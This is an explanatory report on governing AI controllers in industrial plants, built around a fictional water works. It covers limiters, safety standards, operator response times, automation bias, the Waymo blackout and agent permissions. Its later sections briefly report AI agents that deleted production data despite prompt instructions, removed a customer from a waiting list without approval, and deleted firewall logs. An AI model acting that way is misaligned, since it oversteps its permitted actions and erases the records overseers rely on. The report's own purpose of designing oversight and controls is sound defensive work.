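A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant covers 34 years in under two weeks, but the 3/T bound then applies only to the simulated plant. The most detailed international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India has adopted in full as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It recommends validating the simulator before relying on its results, including how closely it reproduces real data and whether it can reveal the faults that matter. It also recommends physical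 tests, which pick up random events nobody thought to simulate.

Engineers accept conventional trips without waiting 34 years, even though the same statistics apply. A trip's logic can be a single comparison, such as "close the valve if acidity leaves this range", which an engineer can check completely. Failure rates for the sensor and valve come from thousands of identical parts in other plants. A learned controller has neither advantage, so the missing factor of ten is usually easier to find outside the model.

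### Limiters and backup controllers

TR 5469 prefers a system that stays safe when its AI fails to one that relies only on better AI. It describes two common designs. A limiter, sometimes called a safety cage, passes on the AI's command if it lies within a set range and otherwise replaces it:

delivered dose = the smaller of the AI's dose and the maximum dose

A backup controller is a conventional program that takes over from the AI when a monitor detects that something looks wrong. The water company's backup could be the rule it used before it had a model, which was to add a fixed amount of caustic soda per litre of water. This rule wastes some chemical, but engineers know how it behaves. CISA and its partners ask operators to define when a plant returns to non-AI control and to include bypassing the AI in their emergency procedures.

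The monitor can check the AI's inputs, its outputs, or both. Checking inputs is hard because the training records may include cold water and fast-flowing water but never both at once, and a monitor that checks each reading separately would accept a combination missing from those records. Checking the dose catches a dangerous command whatever its cause. For the water company, a separate limiter that has its own flow meter and fails no more than 1 time in 10 would bring expected harm under direct control back to 0.0001.

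A limiter works only if its boundary is set correctly. Suppose the pump limit allows twice the normal amount of caustic soda per hour, because twice the normal concentration is still safe. If the flow of water halves at night, pumping at that limit produces four times the normal concentration. If the boundary is too tight, TR 5469 warns that the AI may do little more than follow the limiter, so the company gains little from paying for the model.

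A limiter that checks one command at a time can also miss a dangerous build-up. For example, a tank at the water works might hold as much water as normally passes through it in 30 minutes. If a valve closes and the water stops moving, but the model keeps ordering the normal dose, the pump adds another full dose to the same water every 30 minutes. After half an hour, the concentration reaches twice the normal level, which is the safe limit, even though no single command was unusual.

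To prevent this, the limiter has to check the state of the tank as well as the latest command. Control engineers use a barrier function, which calculates whether the process could still stay safe if the AI gave the worst command available to it. At its maximum speed, twice the normal rate, the pump would raise the concentration by a fifteenth of the normal level each minute. If the pump takes three minutes to stop, the concentration rises by another 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 times the normal level, so the limiter must act at 1.8 times normal to stay within the limit of 2. This method reduces the operating range, and it needs a sound model of the process and a reliable reading from the tank.

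Stopping a process can also be dangerous. Cutting power to the dosing pump leaves the water too acidic, which customers can tolerate for a while, but closing the whole site might let the pressure fall until dirty water enters the pipes. HSE notes that some processes stay safe only if something keeps working, such as emergency cooling or a system that injects a chemical to slow a reaction. These safeguards need power in an emergency, so their power supply must be as reliable as they are. The switch to a backup must also come early enough, because a process with a lot of momentum can pass its limit even after the backup takes over.

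A company must also decide how the AI regains control after a trip. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless the company has a good justification. At the water works, a trip that reset itself would return the pump to a model that was still using readings from the coated sensor. MCAS on the 737 MAX had a similar flaw, because it repeated its command each time the pilots corrected the last one.

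### Standards for AI in safety functions

A company can build the limiter and the trip to IEC 61508 today, because neither contains AI. Using AI inside a safeguard is much harder. TR 5469 acknowledges that mature safety standards don't cover it and that some forbid it. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information rather than requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which are available. For Class III, no methods are yet known that reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models will probably fall into Class II or III.

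The report combines these classes with usage levels, which run from A (AI that forms part of a safeguard) to D (AI that cannot affect one). The dosing model is probably at Level C, because it is outside the trip but its errors determine how often the trip has to act. The report offers no adequate methods for a Class III model at any level except D. A company that can't show how its model works therefore has a strong reason to separate the model from the safeguards and restrict what it can do.

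In 2022, KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* objected that the usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system. KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work. Under the usage levels, an AI function in a small machine and one in a refinery could receive the same classification, and the final version still uses the same two scales. The objection is fair if a company uses the classification alone, but a SIL assessment would separate the two cases because the required level depends on how much harm the safeguard has to prevent.

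The second edition of IEC 61508 is still current. A draft of the third edition from BSI, the British standards body, covers Class I software, and Class II software if the developer also follows a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not list Class III software as covered, although the hardware that runs such software can still have a SIL. IEC registered the part on software for final approval on 1 June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected early in 2027.

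TS 22440 is at an earlier stage of development. The part containing worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of the first part includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Companies already build such systems, so requirements for them would be useful even to a company that never puts AI inside a safeguard.

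Certificates for AI safety have begun to appear, and buyers need to check what they cover. In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026), a German testing company, announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. It certified the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. A good process makes good products more likely, but the certificate gives no failure rate that an engineer could use in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

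### Language models and safety decisions

CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and can invent plausible but false information that may mislead operators.

Alhazmi's results are the strongest evidence against such a firm position, because the best language model had no failures in 39 simulated runs. However, it had only 15 chances to prevent a failure, since basic control was enough in the other 24 runs. With 15 successes out of 15, a failure rate of up to 18 per cent is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence. Claiming SIL 1 would take about 29 successes in a row, and claiming 1 failure in 100 would take about 300. Researchers could run that many simulations fairly easily, but they would still have to show that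 the simulated emergencies resemble the ones a real plant will face.

TR 5469 is more open to AI in safety functions, and is partly meant to help developers use it there. The case for using AI is strongest where no simple device can do the job. A pressure switch can protect a tank, but recognising a person in a robot's path from a camera image may require a learned model. This supports using narrow models that developers can test on large sets of images, more than using a language model that may answer the same question differently each time.

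The agencies do not define "safety decision", and much depends on what the term covers. If it means acting as the trip or the limiter, their position is hard to dispute on the present evidence. If it means any decision that could affect safety, their position would also exclude Alhazmi's design, in which the model chose among prepared actions while the plant kept its automatic shutdown. LOPA can accommodate that design by treating the model as a possible source of errors and giving it no credit as a safeguard. In one of 60 runs where the right response was to do nothing, an intervention by the model led to an automatic shutdown. At that rate, a real plant with one such harmless disturbance a week would have 52 ÷ 60, or nearly one, unnecessary demand on its shutdown system every year.

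## Can a person watching the AI stop an error in time?

Companies often respond to concerns about AI control by saying that a human is in the loop. Whether that person can prevent harm depends first on the process safety time, which is the time between a dangerous fault and the harm it causes if nothing stops it. Within that time, which is 30 minutes at the water works, an instrument has to detect the fault, and an operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and correct it.

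### The operator's 30 minutes

The table shows how long each step takes when one operator supervises all the sites from a control room. In the last column, a second site develops the same fault at the same time, and the operator deals with the first site before turning to the second.

| Step | What happens | Minutes needed | First site: done by minute | Second site: done by minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
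| Detect | The sensor registers the change and the alarm sounds | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Notice | The operator leaves other work and reads the alarm | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Diagnose | The operator decides whether the sensor, pump or model is wrong | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Act | The operator takes the pump from the model and corrects the dose | 5 | 25 | 45 |

The operator saves the first site with five minutes to spare but doesn't correct the second until 15 minutes after unsafe water has left it. The sensors work in parallel, so each further site adds 20 minutes, and the last of n sites is safe after 5 + 20n minutes. If the shared model fails at all 20 sites, the last is safe after 405 minutes, or nearly seven hours.

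An alert operator might notice both alarms together and realise that they have the same cause. The second correction would then take only another five minutes and finish at minute 30, just as the unsafe water leaves. A correction at a third site would still come too late. A single command that removes the model from every pump would avoid the queue, provided the operator is allowed to use it without asking anyone.

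Even at a single site, the five spare minutes may not be enough, because the times are averages. If the total time is normally distributed with a mean of 25 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the operator will be late about 16 times in 100.

An automatic trip shortens the useful time further. A process that drifts out of its normal range usually reaches the alarm setting first, then the trip setting, and finally the unsafe value, according to an article in the refining magazine PTQ (*Revamps 2025 Issue*, 2025). If the trip at the water works acts after 22 minutes, an operator who needs 25 minutes cannot prevent the shutdown, but can still protect customers if the trip fails.

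A person watching a car or a robot arm may have only a second or two to complete all four steps. CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly influences control because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". In such cases a person can investigate afterwards or decide whether the machine should run at all, but cannot be the safeguard against a single bad command.

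### How much credit a safety analysis may give

Safety analysts usually assume that an operator reduces risk by no more than a factor of 10, the figure the water company used earlier. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers alarms that companies rely on to prevent major accidents. A company may claim that such an alarm and the operator's response together reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. If it claims more, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together count as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet IEC 61511. In both cases, HSE expects more documentation, training and testing than for an ordinary alarm.

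*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* lists the conditions for giving an operator's response any credit as a safeguard. The operator must not be the person who caused the problem and must be able to finish responding within the process safety time. The alarm must be clear, the operator must be trained and have written steps to follow, and the company needs evidence that operators reliably succeed. In approval mode, an operator who approves a bad dose is part of the cause, so the company can't also count that operator as the person who will respond to the alarm.

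Companies have not applied these ideas consistently. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some gave alarms no credit, while others allowed a factor of 100. One reason for giving none, according to *LOPA and Human Factors*, is that a site's rate of human error is hard to measure. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to ensure the 90 per cent success rate that a factor of 10 implies. Logerot works for Emerson, which sells control and alarm systems, but the doubt is reasonable. The dosing operator who is late 16 times in 100 would fall short of 90 per cent even if every diagnosis were correct.

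### Alarms compete for the same attention

The calculation allows five minutes for noticing an alarm, which assumes that few others are sounding. The best-known benchmarks come from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users that publishes the guide *Alarm Systems* (fourth edition, 2024). Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives them as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, calls more than ten alarms in ten minutes a flood, meaning more than an operator can effectively manage.

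Alarms in real plants can come faster than operators can handle them. HPOG, an oil and gas human-performance group, cites Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, where operators normally had 300 to 400 alarms a day but once had 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. HPOG says operators in an emergency abandon the alarm list at as few as 10 alarms a minute. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*.

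Central supervision can overload an operator even if each site raises few alarms. If each of the 20 water sites raises one alarm an hour, the control room gets one every three minutes, more than three times the benchmark rate. If a flaw in the shared model triggered one alarm at every site within ten minutes, the control room would get an alarm flood, but a manager reviewing any one site's records would see nothing unusual.

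False alarms make the problem worse. CISA and its partners warn that AI can generate them, and advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose each site has one real bad dose a year, and the program that watches for bad doses raises one false alarm a week. Then 52 of every 53 alarms are false. An operator used to false alarms will probably take longer than five minutes to respond to the real one.

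Some alarm overload is easy to fix. At one petrochemical plant that HPOG describes, nine alarms accounted for 85 per cent of all alarm activity, and one went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed others, which cut the average alarm rate by 26 per cent.

### Automation bias, attention and lost skill

An operator with plenty of time and few alarms may still accept a wrong command. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the machine has raised no alert. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent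 for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their instruments were accurate and contradicted it.

Experienced people are better at catching an AI's errors, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group chose the right category for about 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

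Training in AI doesn't remove the effect either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received correct advice scored 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73 per cent. The trial was small and did not reproduce the pressures of a real ward.

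Attention also fades without any AI. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) showed that a dependable machine can make people less watchful. Participants did several tasks at once while an automatic system looked for engine faults. They noticed about 82 per cent of the faults it missed when its reliability varied, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant. A person supervising a dosing model may therefore be less attentive after it has worked well for a year than in its first week.

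Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes the routine work that keeps operators skilled, then leaves them to take over in the most difficult moments. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced a system to help them find growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Changes in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the drop.

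These percentages come from studies of radiologists and students, so nobody should use them in a safety calculation for a water works. But the effects are in the same direction across very different tasks, and CISA and its partners list over-reliance and skill loss as risks in operational technology. They recommend that staff practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. The water company could also have operators set doses by hand for one shift a month to check whether they still can.

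### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in uncertain cases a car may send a request for remote staff to confirm that it can go, then wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

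Waymo at first treated the number of stalled cars as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles at a hearing in January 2026. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

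The city's account is less reassuring. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A stalled car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city accepts that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

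The two accounts also differ on timing. Waymo says that requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended the service at 5:55. But firefighters had to move one of its cars at the substation where the outage began soon after 2:20, and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Suspending the service stopped new trips, but Waymo still had to park hundreds of cars or bring them back through the same dark junctions.

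A remote team can cope for hours and then fall behind quickly once requests arrive faster than it can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. If 95 arrive each minute, most cars get a prompt answer. If 110 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after an hour a new request waits six minutes behind 600 others. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can work while cars need help at different times, but the power cut led much of the San Francisco fleet to ask at once. A flaw in the shared dosing model would likewise make many demands on the water works operator at once.

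Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars in a particular order. That is hard to do if each assistant handles a request from one car without seeing the whole jam.

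Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. This shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The change may well be right, given the thousands of dark signals the cars crossed that day, but it leaves more of the decisions at those junctions to the software.

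California then introduced new rules, which the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency area, direct their cars to leave within two minutes. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The rules also set qualifications and training for remote staff. Both deadlines protect emergency services, but the rules don't limit how long a car may wait for a response when it requests help.

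### When human approval works

A quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo says its cars can reject such advice, but this one didn't. Senator Markey's office, which investigated remote assistance, says the case casts doubt on the industry's claim that cars ignore dangerous advice.

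Human approval is more likely to stop an error in time when the process is slow. At Oldsmar, the water would have taken at least a day to reach the distribution system, long enough for several people to check it. An operator with 30 minutes can take a sample, but only if approval comes before the pump moves and the existing dose stays safe in the meantime. The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. During a flood, leaving the pump at its last dose carries the same risk as a broken connection. Waymo's cars waited where they were, which was cautious at a single junction but harmful when they blocked an ambulance.

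The number of decisions matters as much as the time for each. If the dosing model recalculates every minute, 20 sites produce 1,200 requests an hour, or one every three seconds, and an operator can do little more than click "approve". It would be better for the operator to approve a range of doses for the shift. The model then has direct control inside the range and needs approval to leave it. If that happens twice a day at each site, the operator gets 40 requests and can spend ten minutes on each, which is less than seven hours of work in 24 hours.

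The operator also needs information that doesn't come from the model or its sensors, such as a reading from a portable acidity meter. The Austin assistant presumably had to judge from what the car transmitted, while a driver at the scene could have looked directly at the bus.

Finally, the operator must be free to refuse. If accepting a dose takes one click but refusing it means a written explanation and a call from the production manager, most operators will learn to accept. A company can test its checks by planting wrong doses that cannot reach the pump in the approval queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If operators catch 29 planted errors in a row, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they miss no more than 1 in 10 errors of that kind. The test is more realistic if the planted doses are rare and arrive at 4 a.m. as well as during the day.

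### The supervisor who takes the blame

CISA and its partners make a reasonable case for keeping people involved. Operators can detect errors, and they know things about the plant that the AI does not, such as which pump is due for repair. Regular involvement also keeps them in practice for emergencies. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies recommend points where a person steps in, triggered by a safety threshold, another sensor or a change in the plant's state. They present no experiments showing how often this works, and their warnings about over-reliance suggest it will sometimes fail.

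In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator with little real control can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

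She could have braked if she had been watching, so some of the blame was fair. The operator at the water works has a stronger defence. If the shared model fails at all 20 sites at once, even a fully attentive operator handling the alarms one by one can save only one site in 30 minutes. Investigators who asked only why the operator missed the other 19 would overlook the managers who assigned 20 sites to one person and gave the model write access to all of them.

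## Who may connect, change and stop the system?

At the water works, giving the model write access and assigning 20 sites to one operator were separate decisions, and managers in different departments may have made them without talking to each other. Being "in charge of the AI" covers at least seven decisions: connecting the system to equipment, setting its operating range, moving it to a less supervised mode, changing the model, bypassing a safeguard, stopping the system and restarting it.

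### How a system can change mode by accident

Suppose the IT department creates an account that lets the dosing model read plant data for a pilot. Six months later, a control engineer adds write permission for an afternoon's test and forgets to remove it. The AI team then installs a version of the model that sends its dose to any pump that will accept one. Operators notice that the dose is now entered automatically and assume that somebody approved the change. The model has gone from advisory mode to direct control without anyone deciding that it should.

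Everyone in this story did their own job. IT staff manage accounts but know little about caustic soda. Control engineers know which programs can write to a controller, but not how the model was trained. The AI team can measure the model's accuracy but may never have visited a site. Plant operators are responsible for the water and safety engineers for the trip, but either group may hear about a new version only after it is running. The vendor can often change the product remotely but knows the least about this plant.

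CISA and its partners compare the division of responsibility to cloud computing, where the customer and supplier are each responsible for part of the system. They advise operators to agree on roles with the AI's manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any firm that installs or manages the system. Their list of key participants within the company includes senior leaders, technical specialists and cybersecurity teams. It doesn't separately mention process safety engineers or shift operators, so a committee built from the list could lack anyone who knows how stopping a pump, for example, would affect the plant.

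### An authority table for the water works

The company can close these gaps by writing a person's name against each decision. The people below are as fictional as the company.

| Decision | Who decides | Who must also agree | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the model to a pump | Ruth Bell, head of treatment | Dana Okoro, control engineer; Colin Reeve, safety engineer | One site at a time |
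| Set or widen the operating range | Ruth Bell | Colin Reeve | Only water conditions that the trial covered |
| Move to a less supervised mode | Helen Marsh, operations director | Ruth Bell, Colin Reeve | Within the limits the board has set |
| Change the model | Tomas Lind, head of the AI team | Ruth Bell, Colin Reeve | The old version stays available |
| Bypass a safeguard | Colin Reeve | The shift supervisor | Eight hours at most, with the model in advisory mode |
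| Stop the model | The operator on duty, or anyone named here | Nobody | The pump switches to its backup rule |
| Restart the model | Ruth Bell | Colin Reeve, the shift supervisor | They know why it stopped |

Anyone listed in the table can refuse a change or return the system to closer supervision, but loosening supervision requires approval from everyone listed in the relevant row. Marsh can overrule a colleague's approval but not a refusal. If Reeve refuses to approve direct control and Marsh still wants it, the model stays in its present mode and the board hears from both of them.

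This gives a cautious engineer the power to block a useful system for years. To limit that power, the company can require Reeve to put each refusal in writing and state what evidence would change his mind. Everyone listed in the table also needs a named deputy, because staff who can't reach Reeve at 2 a.m. will be tempted to go ahead without him.

The condition on bypasses comes from the earlier risk calculation. Under direct control, with the trip switched off and only the pump limit working, the expected harm is 0.1 accidents a year. Eight hours at that rate adds:

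0.1 × 8 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.00009

The site's annual target is 0.0001, so one bypass during a single shift uses nearly all of it. In advisory mode, an operator who catches nine in ten bad doses cuts the added risk to a tenth.

### Management of change, step by step

The process industries already have a procedure for such decisions, management of change. Its best-known legal form is in 29 CFR 1910.119, the process-safety rule of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. The current text is in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. If the rule applied to the caustic soda pumps, the company would have to address five matters before connecting the model:

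1. The technical basis for the change. Engineers would set out why they want the model to control the pump, with the results of the trial.
2. Its effect on safety and health, including how often the trip would now have to act.
3. Changes to operating procedures, such as what the operator does when a dose looks wrong.
4. The period the change needs. A trial would have an end date.
5. Who has to authorise it, which the company can take from the table.

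The company would then train the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects, before the pump starts under the new arrangement. It would also update its procedures and its record of the plant, including the safe operating limits. If the change is big enough to alter that record, the rule also requires a safety review before start-up to confirm that the equipment matches its design and that the training is complete.

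Caustic soda isn't on the rule's list of chemicals. Chlorine, which many water companies use as a disinfectant, is covered at 1,500 pounds (680 kilograms) or more, but the rule exempts remote sites that staff visit only occasionally. The water company would therefore be following OSHA's procedure for its dosing pumps by choice. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a nearly identical requirement, which J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) reproduces.

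### Do retraining, prompt edits and remote updates count as changes?

OSHA's rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. Its requirements date from 1992 and do not mention AI, but the non-mandatory guidance attached to the rule counts "computer program revisions" as changes, along with alterations to alarms and interlocks.

It is safer to treat a retrained model as a change than as a replacement in kind, even if a vendor argues that it does the same job in the same place. Whether it qualifies as a replacement in kind depends on how the company wrote the specification. If the specification requires only "a dose between 0 and 20 milligrams per litre", every model that stays in that range satisfies it, including one that gives the highest dose to the cleanest water. A more useful specification would include, for example, 500 recorded water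 conditions and the acceptable dose for each. Even then, retraining can alter the model's response to conditions outside the 500.

| Event | Is it a change? | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses a new dose within its approved range | No, this is normal operation | Keep the usual records |
| The AI team retrains the model | Yes | Review the new version before it controls a pump |
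| Someone edits the office assistant's prompt | Yes, if the assistant can reach equipment | Have a second person check the edit and test it |
| The vendor updates the model remotely | Yes | Review it as for retraining, before installation |
| A technician fits an identical acidity sensor | Usually not for a simple controller, but possibly for the model | Compare the old and new readings before restoring direct control |

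The table includes the sensor because a replacement can meet its specification and still read slightly higher than the old one, which can make a learned model drift.

Fully reviewing every version is impractical for a model that retrains every day, like the one Luo and colleagues used for cooling. OSHA's guidance suggests a checklist for minor, well-understood changes and a hazard evaluation for complex ones. The company could fully review the retraining process once, including the tests each version must pass, and use a checklist after that. The tests should compare each version with the one people originally approved, because a comparison with yesterday's would miss slow drift.

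A prompt is the standing instructions given to a language model. Editing it can change the model's actions as much as new code would, but anyone with access to the settings page can do it in a minute. A manager who adds "avoid unnecessary pumping" to the office assistant's prompt may not know that one of the pump's night runs maintains the water pressure.

Prompts are also weak safeguards. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes an AI agent that deleted a technology company's production data while trying to fix a problem, even though it had instructions in its prompt not to run destructive or irreversible commands. A reviewer should therefore not count a prompt instruction as a safeguard if the agent's account still allows the forbidden action.

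Temporary changes need the same review as permanent ones. OSHA's guidance attributes a number of catastrophes to temporary changes and advises employers to set a time limit on them and check afterwards that everything has been restored to its original state. Either step would have caught the write permission left over from the pilot.

### Contract terms that keep control with the operator

Under OSHA's rule, the employer has to consider a change before it happens. A company can't do that if its supplier updates the product overnight, so the contract has to give it the right to refuse. The water company could ask for these terms:

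- The vendor installs nothing until a named person at the company accepts it, and describes in advance what has changed and how it tested the new version.
- The company can go back to the previous version, which the vendor supports for at least a year.
- The vendor's remote access stays closed until the company opens it for a single session.
- The company can switch the AI off at any time without losing its warranty, and the equipment then runs under conventional control.
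- If the vendor learns of a dangerous error at another customer's plant, it tells the company within 24 hours.
- The company owns the logs, and the vendor can't train other models on its data without permission.

CISA and its partners recommend more general versions of several of these, and their contract advice also covers the use of plant data. The deadlines and the right to return to an old version are additions for the water works.

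Payment terms can undermine the right to switch the AI off. If the vendor earns a share of the savings, the vendor and the customer both lose money whenever an operator stops the AI, and managers may start asking operators to justify each stop. A fixed fee avoids this.

A company that uses its right to refuse updates may leave open flaws that intruders are already using. The contract should therefore require the vendor to release security fixes separately from changes to the model. If the vendor can't separate them, the company can put the model in advisory mode, install the update at once, and test the new version before restoring write access.

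A proposed US government contract clause would require AI suppliers to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, according to Crowell & Moring. An investigation into an injury can easily last longer, so the water company should ask its supplier to keep logs for years.

### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

The most specific official advice on what AI agents may do is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers agents built on language models. The agencies advise organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility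 and containment over efficiency.

The water company's office assistant would pass this test when it summarises pump reports but fail it when it uses an account that can cancel pump runs. The dosing model is mostly outside the guidance, because it is not a language model and the agencies wrote mainly about office IT. The agencies refer readers to CISA's earlier principles for governance in operational technology.

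The agencies don't define "low-risk". They recommend sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having people, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. They also recommend that several agents and a person all agree before a high-stakes action. This would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work, so the agencies probably expect some organisations to use agents for riskier work than they advise. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model, because they can all make the same mistake.

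It's hard to judge in advance whether a task is low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. Tidying up a pump schedule sounds as harmless as managing a waiting list, but it could carry similar risks.

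### Turning authority into permissions

An authority table affects software only once someone turns it into settings. First, every agent needs its own identity and cryptographic keys. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of these identities and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it. If the dosing model has a different identity at each site, the company can cut it off at one site without affecting the other 19.

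When an agent acts for an employee, its credential should identify both of them. South calls this delegation, as opposed to impersonation, where the agent uses the employee's login. Delegation also helps with what security specialists call the confused deputy problem. For example, a clerk who isn't allowed to change the pump schedule might get the office's AI assistant to change it, because the assistant's account has permission. The company can prevent this by allowing only actions that both the clerk and the assistant have permission to take.

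Write access should be as narrow as the job allows. South describes an agent that runs a city's water network under a permission that requires it to keep reservoirs between two levels and never exceed a set pressure. For the dosing model, a permission might read: "Site 7 only; caustic soda setpoint only; 4 to 16 milligrams per litre; until 6 a.m." The equipment that receives the command has to enforce these limits, since a faulty model can't be relied on to stay within them. Many older industrial controllers carry out commands from any program that can reach them, so the company may have to install a gateway that checks each command first.

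The expiry time ends permissions that people forget to revoke. If the control engineer's test permission had lasted one shift, it would have expired that night. With three shifts a day, 20 sites need 60 renewals a day, and a supervisor who has to approve each one separately will soon stop reading them. Approving all 20 together at each handover reduces the number of approvals to three a day. The model also stops when its permission expires, possibly during a flood, so the pump has to switch to its backup rule instead of holding the last dose.

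South argues that for agents with physical effects, permissions become a core part of the safety system. Permissions can stop the wrong program from accessing a pump, but they can't detect a wrong dose within the permitted range. They also depend on ordinary IT systems, which can fail or be compromised by an intruder. A layer of protection analysis should therefore give them no credit unless engineers have assessed them like any other safeguard.

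Logs show afterwards whether people and software stayed within their authority. For each command, the water company would record the readings, the model version, the credential and the person who authorised it. One command a minute at each of 20 sites makes 28,800 entries a day, which is easy to store. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against letting agents write to their own logs, and want a person to review any request to delete logs. In their example, an employee asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the records because its permissions allow it.

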